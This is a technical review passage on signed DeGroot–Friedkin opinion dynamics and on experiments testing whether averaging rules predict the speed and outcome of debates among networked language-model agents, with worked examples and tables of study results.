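$$\sum_{j \neq \text{top}} \left(1 - \sqrt{1 - r_j/r_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

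If the total is 1 or more, no agent gets a majority. The total is 1.18 for the cooperative group and 0.61 for the group with a weight of −0.2, so agent 1 becomes a majority leader in the second group. A quicker test uses only the highest centrality. If a single agent has that centrality and it is at most $(n-1)/(3n-4)$ for n agents, no agent gets a majority. This limit is 0.4 for three agents and about 0.36 for five.

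The following table shows the agents' powers as agent 2's weight on agent 3 changes and its weight on agent 1 makes up the difference. The agents start with equal self-weights, and the powers are listed in the order of agents 1, 2 and 3.

| Agent 2's weight on agent 3 | Power in the first debate | Agent 1's power in the tenth debate | Power in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (cooperative) | 0.375, 0.313, 0.313 | 0.428 | 0.429, 0.286, 0.286 |
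| 0 (ignores agent 3) | 0.455, 0.318, 0.227 | 0.676 | 0.706, 0.176, 0.118 |
| −0.2 | 0.495, 0.321, 0.183 | 0.818 | 0.961, 0.025, 0.014 |
| −0.3 | 0.516, 0.323, 0.161 | 0.879 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the last row, agent 1's power rises from 0.516 in the first debate to 0.615 in the second and 0.682 in the third, then continues toward 1. It would be hard to tell a majority leader from complete dominance in practice, since after ten debates agent 1 has 82 percent of the power in one case and 88 percent in the other.

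In the cooperative case, final power follows the order of the centralities. The proof also applies here because it requires only that the centralities be positive. Under complete dominance, the centralities still predict the winner, but all the other models end with zero power.

### How a centrality can pass one half

In a cooperative group, no centrality can be greater than ½, because no listener can give an agent more than all of its attention. A negative weight removes that limit. With −0.3 on agent 3, agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 1.3, and agent 1's centrality is

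$$1.3 \times 0.323 + 0.6 \times 0.161 = 0.516$$

Agent 1 passes ½ when the excess it gets from agent 2 is greater than the amount agent 3 withholds. In this example, that happens when agent 2's weight on agent 3 drops below −2/9 (about −0.22).

The proof that such an agent takes everything is short. According to the update formula, agent 1's self-weight rises from one issue to the next if

$$r_1 > \sum_{j \neq 1} r_j\,\frac{x_1}{1 - x_j}$$

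Self-weights add up to 1, so $1-x_j$ is at least $x_1$ and none of the fractions exceeds 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most $1-r_1$, which is at most $r_1$ when $r_1 \ge 1/2$. The inequality is strict when there are three or more agents and none starts with all the self-weight. Agent 1's self-weight then rises after every issue and converges to 1.

In the cooperative model, only the centre of a perfect star could end up with all the power. Repelling ties make this outcome much easier to reach. If agents 2 and 3 repel each other equally, agent 1's centrality is above ½ however weak the repulsion is. When both ties are −0.2, it is 0.545.

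### Who gains and who loses

The repelling tie has different effects on the three agents.

Agent 3, whose proposals agent 2 moves away from, loses power in every debate. In the first debate, its power falls from 0.313 to 0.183 when agent 2 gives it a weight of −0.2. The size of the loss depends on agent 2's centrality, which multiplies the negative weight in the equation for $r_3$, so agent 3 would lose nothing if nobody listened to agent 2.

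The power of agent 2, the hostile listener, hardly changes in the first debate, from 0.313 to 0.321. Centrality depends on who listens to an agent, and agents 1 and 3 listen to agent 2 as much as before. In the long run, though, agent 2 also loses almost all its power, ending at 0.025 instead of 0.286, because reflected appraisal magnifies agent 1's lead over both other agents.

Agent 1 gains the most power, although the repelling tie is between the other two agents. This happens even if it starts with no more power than they do. If all three agents originally divide their attention evenly, each has a third of the power. If only agent 2 then changes its weights, to 1.2 on agent 1 and −0.2 on agent 3, the powers in the first debate become 0.489, 0.333 and 0.178. Over later debates, agent 1's share rises to 91 percent.

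This prediction depends partly on the group's size. In a group of three, any weight agent 2 takes away from agent 3 can only go to agent 1. In a larger group, it might go to one ally or spread over several agents, and the model doesn't predict which. An experimenter would have to measure what a hostile listener moves toward as well as what it moves away from.

Much of the shift also comes before any weight is negative. When agent 2 stops listening to agent 3, agent 1's power in the first debate rises from 0.375 to 0.455. Lowering the weight further to −0.2 adds only 0.041. A third agent's gain in power would therefore not be enough to establish a repelling tie between two others, because one agent ignoring another has the same kind of effect.

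Repulsion also shortens the dominance of an overconfident speaker. Suppose agent 3 starts with a self-weight of 0.9 and the others with 0.05 each. If agent 2's weight on agent 3 is −0.3, agent 3 has 65, 31 and 15 percent of the power in the first three debates, compared with 81, 69 and 55 percent in the cooperative group. With repulsion, agent 1 is already ahead of agent 3 in the second debate.

### Positive centralities without agreement

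Luan and colleagues give a four-agent group to show why they need the contractivity condition:

| Listener | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 | Weight on agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.78 | −0.92 |
| Agent 2 | 0.93 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| Agent 3 | −0.89 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Agent 4 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0 |

This matrix is eventually stochastic, and its centralities are all positive: 0.373, 0.508, 0.113 and 0.005. Under the rule for complete dominance, agent 2 should eventually win because its centrality is above ½. But if agent 3 is the immovable leader, the largest eigenvalue has magnitude 1.22. The other agents' opinions then swing from one side of agent 3's opinion to the other, moving about 22 percent farther from it each round.

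The model can still predict who dominates this group, but only from some starting self-weights. If the self-weights start equal, the first debate reaches a consensus, and each agent's power equals its centrality. The next two debates also settle, and agent 2's power rises from 0.51 to 0.59 and then 0.64. If agent 3 instead starts with a self-weight of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, opinions diverge in the first debate. Without a consensus, there are no shares of influence over it, so the model can't be used to identify a dominant agent.

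Such a group is also sensitive to measurement error. Agent 4's centrality is tiny because the positive weights it gets from the other agents almost exactly cancel agent 1's weight of −0.92. If that weight were −0.94, with the extra 0.02 going to agent 2, agent 4's centrality would be negative. Before trusting a ranking, an experimenter would need to check the contractivity condition on both the estimated matrix and matrices with slightly different weights.

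### Linked topics

Groups often discuss several connected questions at once, such as whether a drug is safe and whether a regulator should approve it. Luan and colleagues give each agent a logic matrix, a table of how strongly its opinion on one topic depends on its opinions on the others. These matrices can differ between agents.

In this model, if the rows of every logic matrix add up to 1 and the debate converges to a consensus, the links between topics don't affect an agent's overall power, so influence on a pivotal topic brings no extra power. An agent's power is its total influence over all the topics. The logic matrices shift influence between topics without changing any agent's total, so the same formula and centralities apply as for a single topic.

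Luan and colleagues regard this as a limitation of adding up influence. They describe a specialist that interprets everything through one favourite topic and takes in almost nothing directly from the other topics. An agent with broad connections can still influence the specialist by passing on information about another topic in a form that affects the favourite one. The totals don't show this indirect influence. They also don't show which topics an agent dominates. In a debate about a drug, two agents could have equal overall power even though one dominates on safety and the other on cost.

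These results are mathematical, and the only trials of them are simulations of three agents discussing three topics.

### Stubborn agents and group accuracy

The signed DeGroot–Friedkin model leaves out stubbornness, but signed versions of the Friedkin–Johnsen update include it for both kinds of negative tie. *A Signed Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Arbitrary Network Topologies* (Shrinate and Tripathy, 2025) uses opposing ties and determines which agents contribute to the final opinions. In this model, a stubborn agent prevents the collapse to zero because it keeps returning to its initial opinion.

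Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, use repelling ties and allow an agent's social power to be negative. Raising such an agent's initial opinion lowers the group's final average. They interpret this as the group treating the agent's influence as harmful.

Stubbornness can produce negative power even when every centrality is positive. In one of their three-agent examples, the agents' powers without stubbornness are 0.122, 0.684 and 0.194. With stubbornness values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, they become 0.158, 0.932 and −0.090. The third agent falls from second place to last, so ranking the agents by centrality no longer predicts their ranking by power.

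The ranking in the running example is less fragile. With a weight of −0.3 on agent 3, equal self-weights and a stubbornness of 0.5 for every agent, the powers in a single debate are 0.428, 0.325 and 0.247. The order is the same as without stubbornness, but agent 1's lead is smaller. The reliability of the signed model's ranking therefore depends on how stubborn the agents are, and particularly on whether some are much more stubborn than others.

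Razaq and Altafini also ask when a group with repelling ties becomes more accurate. They assume that each agent's initial opinion is right on average but has some random error, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the errors are independent and the powers $p_i$ add up to 1, the group's final average is also right on average, and its variance is

$$\sum_i p_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

Debate improves accuracy if this is lower than the variance of the plain average of the initial opinions. The best powers are inversely proportional to the agents' error variances, so the most accurate agents should have the most influence.

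In the debate where agent 1 eventually takes all the power, the group ends up more accurate than the plain average only if agent 1's error variance is less than a quarter of the average error variance of the other two. If all three are equally accurate, agent 1's complete dominance triples the error variance relative to the plain average. Nothing in the signed DeGroot–Friedkin model makes the more accurate agent dominant, and agent 1 became dominant here because of the repelling tie between the other two.

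A negative power doesn't necessarily harm accuracy. In another example from Razaq and Altafini, the powers are −0.117, 0.777 and 0.340, and the first agent's error variance is six times that of each of the others. The group's variance falls from 0.89 to 0.80. Giving the first agent a small positive power of 1/13 and the others 6/13 each would reduce it further, to 0.46.

The benefit can also be temporary. Razaq and Altafini model a group that discusses the same topic repeatedly, starting each discussion with the final opinions from the previous one. In one case, the variance falls from 1 to 0.74 after the first discussion but eventually rises to 1.75. By then one agent's power is 1.08 and another's is −0.31.

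When the agents' errors are correlated, giving one agent negative power can make the group most accurate. Suppose agent A's error has a variance of 1, agent B's has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 1.5, so B tends to make the same mistakes as A in a more extreme form. The most accurate combination gives A a weight of 1.25 and B a weight of −0.25. Its error variance is 0.875, lower than A's alone, because subtracting some of B's opinion cancels part of the error they share. Copies of one language model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so a repelling tie between them could sometimes make the group's answer more accurate.

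## Twenty networked models: the speed of agreement is predicted, the outcome is not

The calculations for both debates assume that a group ends at a weighted average of its members' starting opinions. If it doesn't, there are no shares of influence to rank, whether the ties are positive or negative. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, using language models with no negative ties, which should be the easiest case. They found that DeGroot's rule predicts how fast such a group agrees but not what it agrees on.

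### The experiment

Each group had 20 agents, all copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which exchanged short statements for 80 rounds. The topics were Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. In the main runs, each agent was equally likely to start in favor, neutral or against. The prompt for a Bitcoin supporter, for example, was to impersonate someone who loves Bitcoin.

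Most groups communicated over a random graph, in which each possible one-way tie exists with a fixed probability, usually between 0.15 and 0.35. An agent therefore typically read messages from three to seven others. A few groups used a ring or a fully connected network. Each network stayed the same for all 80 rounds.

Researchers can't directly set how much weight a language model gives its peers' opinions, so Yazici and colleagues stated the weights in the prompt. They told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and to split the remaining 0.20 equally among their neighbours. For "open-minded" agents, the weights were 0.60 and 0.40. They also called self-confident agents stubborn in the prompt, but the 0.80 was a self-weight, not γ. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, scored every message from "against" to "for", and the researchers converted the scores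 to a scale from 0 to 1.

They used the stated weights to calculate the consensus each group would reach under DeGroot's rule. They call this a centrality-weighted average, but their centralities depend on the self-weights as well as on R, so these centralities are social power. Since power is proportional to $r_i/(1-x_i)$, a self-confident agent should have twice the power of an open-minded agent with the same $r_i$. In a fully connected group with ten of each, each self-confident agent would have a power of 1/15 and each open-minded agent 1/30.

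### How fast the groups agreed

In 50 runs about Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve (R² = 0.965). Over all 315 runs with stated weights, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083, so the agents had nearly reached consensus.

DeGroot's rule also predicts the speed. The largest eigenvalue of the table of weights is 1, and the next largest in absolute value, $\lambda_2$, determines how much disagreement survives each round in the long run. For agents A and B in the two-agent example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.4, which is why the gap between them shrank to 40 percent of its size in every round. The number of rounds it takes for disagreement to halve is

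$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

The speed of agreement varies a great deal between networks. If all 20 agents are self-confident and fully connected, $\lambda_2$ is 0.789 and disagreement halves in 2.9 rounds. If the same agents form a ring and each hears only its two neighbours, $\lambda_2$ is 0.990 and disagreement takes about 70 rounds to halve.

Yazici and colleagues ran 113 more experiments to get a wider range of eigenvalues, varying the self-weight of self-confident agents between 0.65 and 0.90. The measured halving times closely matched the formula. Groups with more ties also agreed faster and more completely, as the theory predicts.

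### Where the groups ended

The forecast of the consensus itself failed. Its root mean squared error was 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

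An error of 0.32 is large here because the forecasts barely varied. With starting opinions drawn evenly from 0, 0.5 and 1, and 20 agents of equal power, the forecast averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.09. DeGroot's rule therefore predicted that almost every group would end near the middle, but many must have ended well to one side.

This also limits what we can learn from the category test. If the three categories divide the scale evenly, the forecast is almost always "neutral", so its hit rate mostly reflects how often groups ended up neutral. The test shows that the predicted level was wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether the more powerful agents pulled the outcome slightly toward their own side.

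A further 150 runs, on Bitcoin and veganism, started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. Yazici and colleagues suggest that Gemini acquired these biases in training, and they report seeing biases in other models too.

### Whether the agents followed their weights

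An agent might not follow the numbers in its prompt. If so, the forecast used the wrong weights, and its failure would reflect a problem with the prompting rather than with the averaging model.

The stated self-weights did have some effect. When Yazici and colleagues removed them in 108 runs but still described the agents as self-confident or open-minded, the final standard deviation was 0.165, about twice as high as with the weights stated. The match in halving times also suggests that agents gave their neighbours roughly the total weight the prompt specified.

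But a correct speed doesn't guarantee correct powers. Two agents with self-weights of 0.7 each have the same $\lambda_2$ as A and B, but their powers are equal. In a larger group, an agent could also give its neighbours the right total weight while putting most of it on one of them.

The topic bias is much harder to explain by wrong weights. The researchers assigned stances at random, so with any fixed, non-negative weights, supporters and opponents would on average hold equally powerful positions, and neither side would have a lasting advantage. For weights alone to produce the Bitcoin results, opponents would need more influence than supporters wherever they were in the network, and on veganism the supporters would need more. Such weights depend on what an agent says, so an interaction matrix drawn up before the debate can't include them.

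### What is left of an agent's power

In the fully connected group with ten agents of each kind, switching one self-confident agent from "against" to "for" should raise the consensus by that agent's power, 0.067. If the group ends in nearly the same place whatever its starting opinions, the actual change is close to zero for every agent, including the most central one. The DeGroot–Friedkin model would still assign powers that add up to 1, even though the total influence they divide would be close to zero.

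The predicted speed of agreement can be right even when the predicted outcome is wrong, because a test of speed measures only the differences between agents and can't detect a drift they all share. Suppose that A and B, after averaging, both drop by another 0.05 in every round. The gap between them still shrinks to 40 percent of its previous size each round, but the weighted average of their opinions falls from 0.70 to 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 in the first three rounds.

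In this example, A's starting opinion still counts for twice as much as B's until the opinions reach the end of the scale. A predicted ranking might therefore hold for a while despite a shared drift, particularly in an ordinary debate of two or three rounds, but after 80 rounds there may be no influence left to rank. Someone could test this by rerunning a debate with one agent's stance reversed. Groups of 20 would be a poor choice because the predicted change of 0.067 is smaller than the disagreement that remained at the end of a typical run. A group of three or four, or a network close to a star, would give a clearer result.

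Yazici and colleagues drew their main results from one older model, chosen because it was cheap and fast, but the problem also appears in other models. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Adding to the prediction a pull toward an opinion specific to the model and topic reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent. Estimating a separate weight for every tie improved predictions of new runs little or not at all.

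### Questions on which averaging works better

If a model's prior leanings cause the failure, averaging should do better on questions where the model has none. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds, then fitted DeGroot weights to the copies' opinions. The squared errors summed to 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the researchers fitted about 20 free weights to 95 updates they had already seen.

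In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real forecast. They gave agents noisy private estimates of an unknown number and calculated each agent's expected influence from its place in the network. The average of the private estimates, weighted by expected influence, tracked the group's final estimate well, with a slope of 0.88 and an R² of 0.74.

Their setup helped the theory. A model has no reason to favour one value of an arbitrary number. The program also showed each agent only the peers that accounted for most of the calculated influence on it, so the agent couldn't give much weight to the rest. And the agents stayed anchored to their private estimates, which kept the starting opinions in play, although Liu and colleagues estimated the strength of the anchoring from the finished runs. So starting opinions and network position can predict a group's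 conclusion, at least on a neutral question where the experimenter controls what each agent reads.

### Eight smaller models and factual claims

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) drew a broader conclusion from eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The agents estimated the probability that each of 45 factual claims was true. Fifteen claims were true, 15 were false (such as "Bats are blind") and 15 were uncertain. Dhayalkar calculated each estimate from the probabilities the model gave to the possible two-digit answers, which avoids random variation between replies and the need for a second model to score them.

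The study began with single exchanges. Each prompt contained a chat history in which the model had already stated an estimate, followed by another participant's estimate, and the model then gave a new one. Dhayalkar combined seven starting estimates, seven peer estimates, four wordings and all 45 claims, and added control runs without a peer message. This came to 73,080 exchanges. If an agent's estimate goes from $y_i$ to $y_i'$ after it hears $y_j$, the weight it gave the peer is

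$$\frac{y_i' - y_i}{y_j - y_i}$$

A negative value means that the agent moved away from the peer's estimate.

| Model | Updates outside the range of the two estimates | The same, counting only moves against the model's own drift | Negative weights | Average shift on true claims | Average shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
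| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The negative weights may not correspond to the repelling ties of the signed model, although Dhayalkar describes them as active repulsion. Suppose a model has stated 50 percent for a false claim and goes down to 41 after receiving a peer's answer of 80. The formula gives a weight of −0.3. But if the model would have gone down to 35 without any message, the peer's answer raised its estimate. The figures in the table's third column are corrected for this drift and are much lower than those in the second. The negative weights have no such correction, so they can't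 be used to count repelling ties.

Dhayalkar next ran 640 real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on four kinds of network: complete, ring, star and small-world (mostly local ties with a few shortcuts). On false claims, changing the network moved the final average by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups of Gemma-3-4B ended at 0.79 on these claims, and groups of Llama-3.1-8B ended at 0.14.

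For larger groups, Dhayalkar turned the measured exchanges into an update rule and simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. If averaging preserved the group's mean, raising the starting mean by 0.1 would raise the final mean by 0.1, a slope of 1. The slope was close to zero for the two smallest Qwen models and for Llama, and between 0.17 and 0.49 for four others. Only Qwen2.5-3B kept the classical pattern. Network connectivity alone explained none of the variation in the final mean.

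Wording mattered more. With everything else the same, simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B ended at an average of 0.30 when every agent sounded certain and 0.61 when every agent hedged. An agent's influence can thus depend on how it phrases its messages, which a fixed interaction matrix cannot represent.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Yazici and colleagues and Dhayalkar both found that the final opinions depended heavily on the model's leanings about the topic and much less on the starting opinions than DeGroot's rule requires. Their agreement carries some weight because the studies used different models, kinds of question and ways of measuring opinions.

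Yazici and colleagues found that the network predicts the speed of agreement, whereas Dhayalkar concludes that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. Dhayalkar's measure of connectivity is also written $\lambda_2$ but is calculated from the ties alone. In the classical theory it too predicts speed, not the opinion the group settles on. In a group of 10,000 whose starting opinions are unrelated to their positions in the network, DeGroot's rule puts the consensus close to the starting mean on most networks. Finding that connectivity has no effect on the final mean is therefore not evidence against the rule, although the low slopes are.

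The findings still differ on how smoothly groups agree. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12, the range of opinions widened in 5.9 to 25.6 percent of rounds, depending on the model, which cannot happen under DeGroot's rule. Yazici and colleagues averaged disagreement over many runs, which would hide occasional widening. Most of Dhayalkar's simulated groups without stubborn members still reached agreement, including all of those that used Llama or Gemma-3-4B.

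Passaro, Flint and colleagues (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026) found a similar split between speed and outcome in another task. They simulated up to 100,000 agents playing a game in which pairs try to settle on the same word, using response rules extracted from four language models. Sparse networks slowed agreement up to twelvefold, but in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network.

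But position mattered a great deal for agents that never changed their word. On the most unequal network, the median share of such agents needed to overturn an established word was 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when placed at random and 35 percent when they held the least connected positions. Dhayalkar found that making up to 10 percent of agents stubborn mostly prevented agreement and moved the final mean by at most 0.15. That is compatible with a 16 percent threshold for random positions, but Dhayalkar didn't test whether well-connected stubborn agents would do better. An ordinary agent's starting opinion may fade, while a committed agent in a central position still has considerable power because it repeats its view in every round.

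Dhayalkar's simulations also left out the effect of how many neighbours hold a view, because each agent heard only one neighbour per round. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running Mistral 7B how many of their contacts had shared a political post and asked whether they would share it too. Agents shared it at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

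The proportion is the same in both cases, so a weight measured with one audience size may be wrong for another. Once Baumann and Starnini measured responses separately for each number of contacts, they could predict how far posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. In a debate where every agent reads all the others, the interaction matrix would likewise have to be measured while agents read that many messages at once, which pairwise tests like Dhayalkar's may not do.

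## Debates that end outside the range of the starting opinions

The groups of 20 agents whose consensus DeGroot's rule failed to predict had starting opinions at both ends of the scale. Their consensus could therefore differ from the prediction but couldn't fall outside the range of starting opinions. When a group's starting opinions cover only part of the scale, its consensus can fall outside their range, and no weighted average of those opinions with non-negative weights could produce that result.

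### Why an average stays in range

Write $y_j(t)$ for agent j's opinion after round t, and let M be the highest starting opinion. If no opinion is above M after round t, none is above M after the next round either:

$$y_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t) \;\le\; \sum_j w_{ij}\,M = M$$

The inequality requires non-negative weights, and the last step requires that they add up to 1. The same argument with the lowest starting opinion gives a lower limit. Stubbornness doesn't change these limits, because the extra term in the Friedkin–Johnsen update is a starting opinion. In a multiple-choice debate, the limits apply to the probability of each option separately.

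### Three models diagnosing diseases

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found debates that ended outside the range of the agents' starting opinions. In each debate, the agents were three copies of one model. Each agent read a list of symptoms, ranked the five most likely diseases out of 42, and gave a probability for each disease. The agents then revised their answers for five rounds, arranged in a ring so that each read only one other agent's answer. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b each debated ten cases three times.

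In the Llama debates, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose above the highest starting value by 0.22 on average, and by more than 0.10 in 77 percent of runs. The average rise above that value was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.07 for gpt-oss, and it was more than 0.10 in only about a quarter of their runs.

With a threshold of 0.02, all three models left the range of starting opinions in about 75 percent of runs, but random variation could explain much of that. The comparison is between three starting values and 15 later ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be among the later ones five times out of six.

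Leaving the range did not make a model more accurate either. Llama's groups ranked the correct disease first at the end of 43 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for each of the other models.

### The hidden anchor

To explain the overshoot, Pokharel and Dantu add a third force to the update. Each agent has a hidden anchor $h_i$, an opinion that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbour says:

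$$y_i(t+1) = y_i(t) + c\,[y_j(t) - y_i(t)] + g_i\,[h_i - y_i(t)]$$

Here j is the one agent that agent i reads, c is the strength of j's influence, and $g_i$ is the strength of the anchor's pull. They call this model closed-loop, an engineering term for a system that uses feedback to steer toward a target. It becomes DeGroot's rule when $g_i = 0$ and the Friedkin–Johnsen update when the anchor is the agent's own starting opinion.

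If all three agents start at 0.60 and share an anchor of 0.95, with a pull of 0.34, their opinions rise to 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91 over five rounds. Similarly, in one Llama debate about a COVID case, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs and the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

The anchors come from fitting the equation to the agents' movements. The last three rows of the table give R², the share of variation in round-to-round changes that each model explained in runs left out of the fitting. A negative value means the model predicted worse than the average change would have.

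| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of the anchor's pull | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Median distance of the anchors outside the starting range | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R², DeGroot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| R², Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| R², hidden anchor | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |

The pull is about equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's anchors lie far from its agents' starting opinions. That explains why Llama's debates so often end outside the range of those opinions, while the other models' debates mostly stay near it.

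Only Llama's results clearly favour the hidden anchor. The average for gpt-oss is −0.94, almost entirely because of one disease. Without that disease it is about zero, which is still worse than DeGroot's rule. Even Llama's estimates are unreliable, because each run has only five updates. On the COVID case, Pokharel and Dantu report an R² of 0.81 for unseen runs in one analysis and −0.12 in another. They also infer the anchor entirely from the agents' answers, so it may not correspond to any belief stored inside the model.

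### Trained views, new arguments and repulsion

A fitted anchor describes the movement without identifying its cause. Training may have given the model a view on the question that every copy returns to. The agents may also produce arguments during the debate that none of them had considered at the start. Or they may be repelling one another, since averaging is not guaranteed to keep opinions within their starting range if any weight is negative.

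Take the three-agent group where agent 2 gives agent 3 a weight of −0.2, with equal self-weights. If agents 1 and 2 are at 0.6 and agent 3 is at 0.3, agent 2 moves to 0.64, above every opinion in the group.

Starting all the agents from the same opinion would distinguish repulsion from a hidden anchor, because repelling ties don't move a group that already agrees, while an anchor keeps pulling the group toward its own value. The Llama debate about COVID comes close to this test, so its climb from 0.60 to 0.93 is very hard to attribute to repelling ties. An opposing tie would instead have lowered a shared opinion of 0.60.

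When the starting opinions differ, an experimenter can change only the speaker's opinion and repeat the exchange. If the speaker, agent 3, starts at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the repelling tie moves agent 2 to 0.61 instead of 0.64. If agent 2 placed a positive weight on agent 3, the same change would move agent 2 higher, wherever agent 2's anchor was.

The effect of a trained view is harder to distinguish from that of new arguments. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes directional updating, in which an argument for one side moves listeners toward that side whatever they already believe. Agents that agree can then push one another further, as a shared anchor would. Running an agent without peers removes the other agents' arguments, but the agent may still think of new ones when it reconsiders alone.

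### Evidence for each explanation

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), 95 agents running Qwen3-8B discussed vaccination in pairs. The paper reported repulsion, meaning that the listener moved away from its neighbour's opinion, in 29.6 to 38.8 percent of interactions.

However, the average opinion rose in every version of the simulation, and no run left out the neighbours. Some of the apparent repulsion may therefore be drift that would have happened anyway, as with Dhayalkar's negative weights. The better evidence for repulsion is that agents often became less favourable after talking to someone much more favourable, against the overall trend. Zhang and Jiang would still have to show that the same agent ends up more favourable after talking to a less favourable neighbour to establish a negative weight.

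*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) provides more direct evidence for a trained view. The researchers had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements, on topics ranging from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. They also asked each model for its opinion without assigning it one. Pairs often converged near that opinion, usually after a single exchange. When the researchers trained versions of Mixtral on messages with different views of climate change, the opinion each version moved toward shifted accordingly.

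The pull toward a topic-specific opinion was the best single predictor of opinion change in all six models. In the two more capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's influence tended to be at least as strong as this pull. These two also changed their opinions the least, so the other agent's influence looks large partly because the pull was weak.

Brockers and colleagues also found that some models, especially Llama 3.1 8B, drifted toward agreement with whatever statement they discussed. The researchers could detect this because they also asked about the negated statement. An experimenter who uses only one wording could mistake this tendency for an anchor that reflects the model's view of the topic.

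The evidence for new arguments as a cause is weaker. Discussion in human groups often moves opinions further in the direction the group already favoured, and one explanation is that members hear arguments that are new to them. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports no such movement among language-model agents by default, with an average shift of −0.09 scale points. Telling agents that they find unfamiliar arguments easier to accept changed the average shift by 0.19 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.56 across the 24 configurations of the default version.

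On reasoning questions, *When Debate Helps* (2026) links the gain from debate to whether the correct answer was already among the agents' proposals. This suggests that debate mostly selects among existing answers. One exception is a fact-checking debate in *MAD-Fact* (2025) where all three agents began with a wrong answer. One agent changed its answer in the second round, and the group ended with the correct answer.

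### Which additions improve the fit

Probine and colleagues tested several additions to DeGroot's rule on their groups of 30 agents, which discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. One was stubbornness, and another was a preference for like-minded agents, which gives a neighbour less weight the further its opinion is from the listener's. A third was a bias term, which works like the hidden anchor but is the same for all agents.

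Only the bias term substantially reduced the error in the predicted average opinion, by 81 to 88 percent for Llama 3.1 and by 56 to 66 percent for Qwen3. The reductions for Gemma 3 mostly fell in between, although its error on climate change rose slightly. Adding stubbornness left the error almost unchanged. Adding a preference for like-minded agents changed it by a few percent at most, and made no measurable difference once the bias term was included. The bias term did little to improve predictions of how widely opinions differed.

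For several combinations of model and topic, versions without any influence from neighbours best predicted the average or the distribution of opinions. This is because agents gave their neighbours only 0.4 to 17 percent of the fitted weight in each round. They gave 17 to 37 percent to the shared opinion, less than 4 percent to their own starting opinion, and most of the rest to their current opinion.

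These weights also determine how much the starting opinions matter in the long run. An agent's current opinion and those of its neighbours only pass on what is already in the group, so the final opinions depend on the two fixed sources:

$$\text{share of all starting opinions} = \frac{\text{weight on starting opinion}}{\text{weight on starting opinion} + \text{weight on shared opinion}}$$

For Llama on gun control, this is 0.038/(0.038 + 0.289), or about 12 percent. Across the nine combinations of model and topic, it ranges from 0 to 12 percent. Together, the 30 agents therefore have at most about an eighth of the power that the DeGroot–Friedkin model would divide among them.

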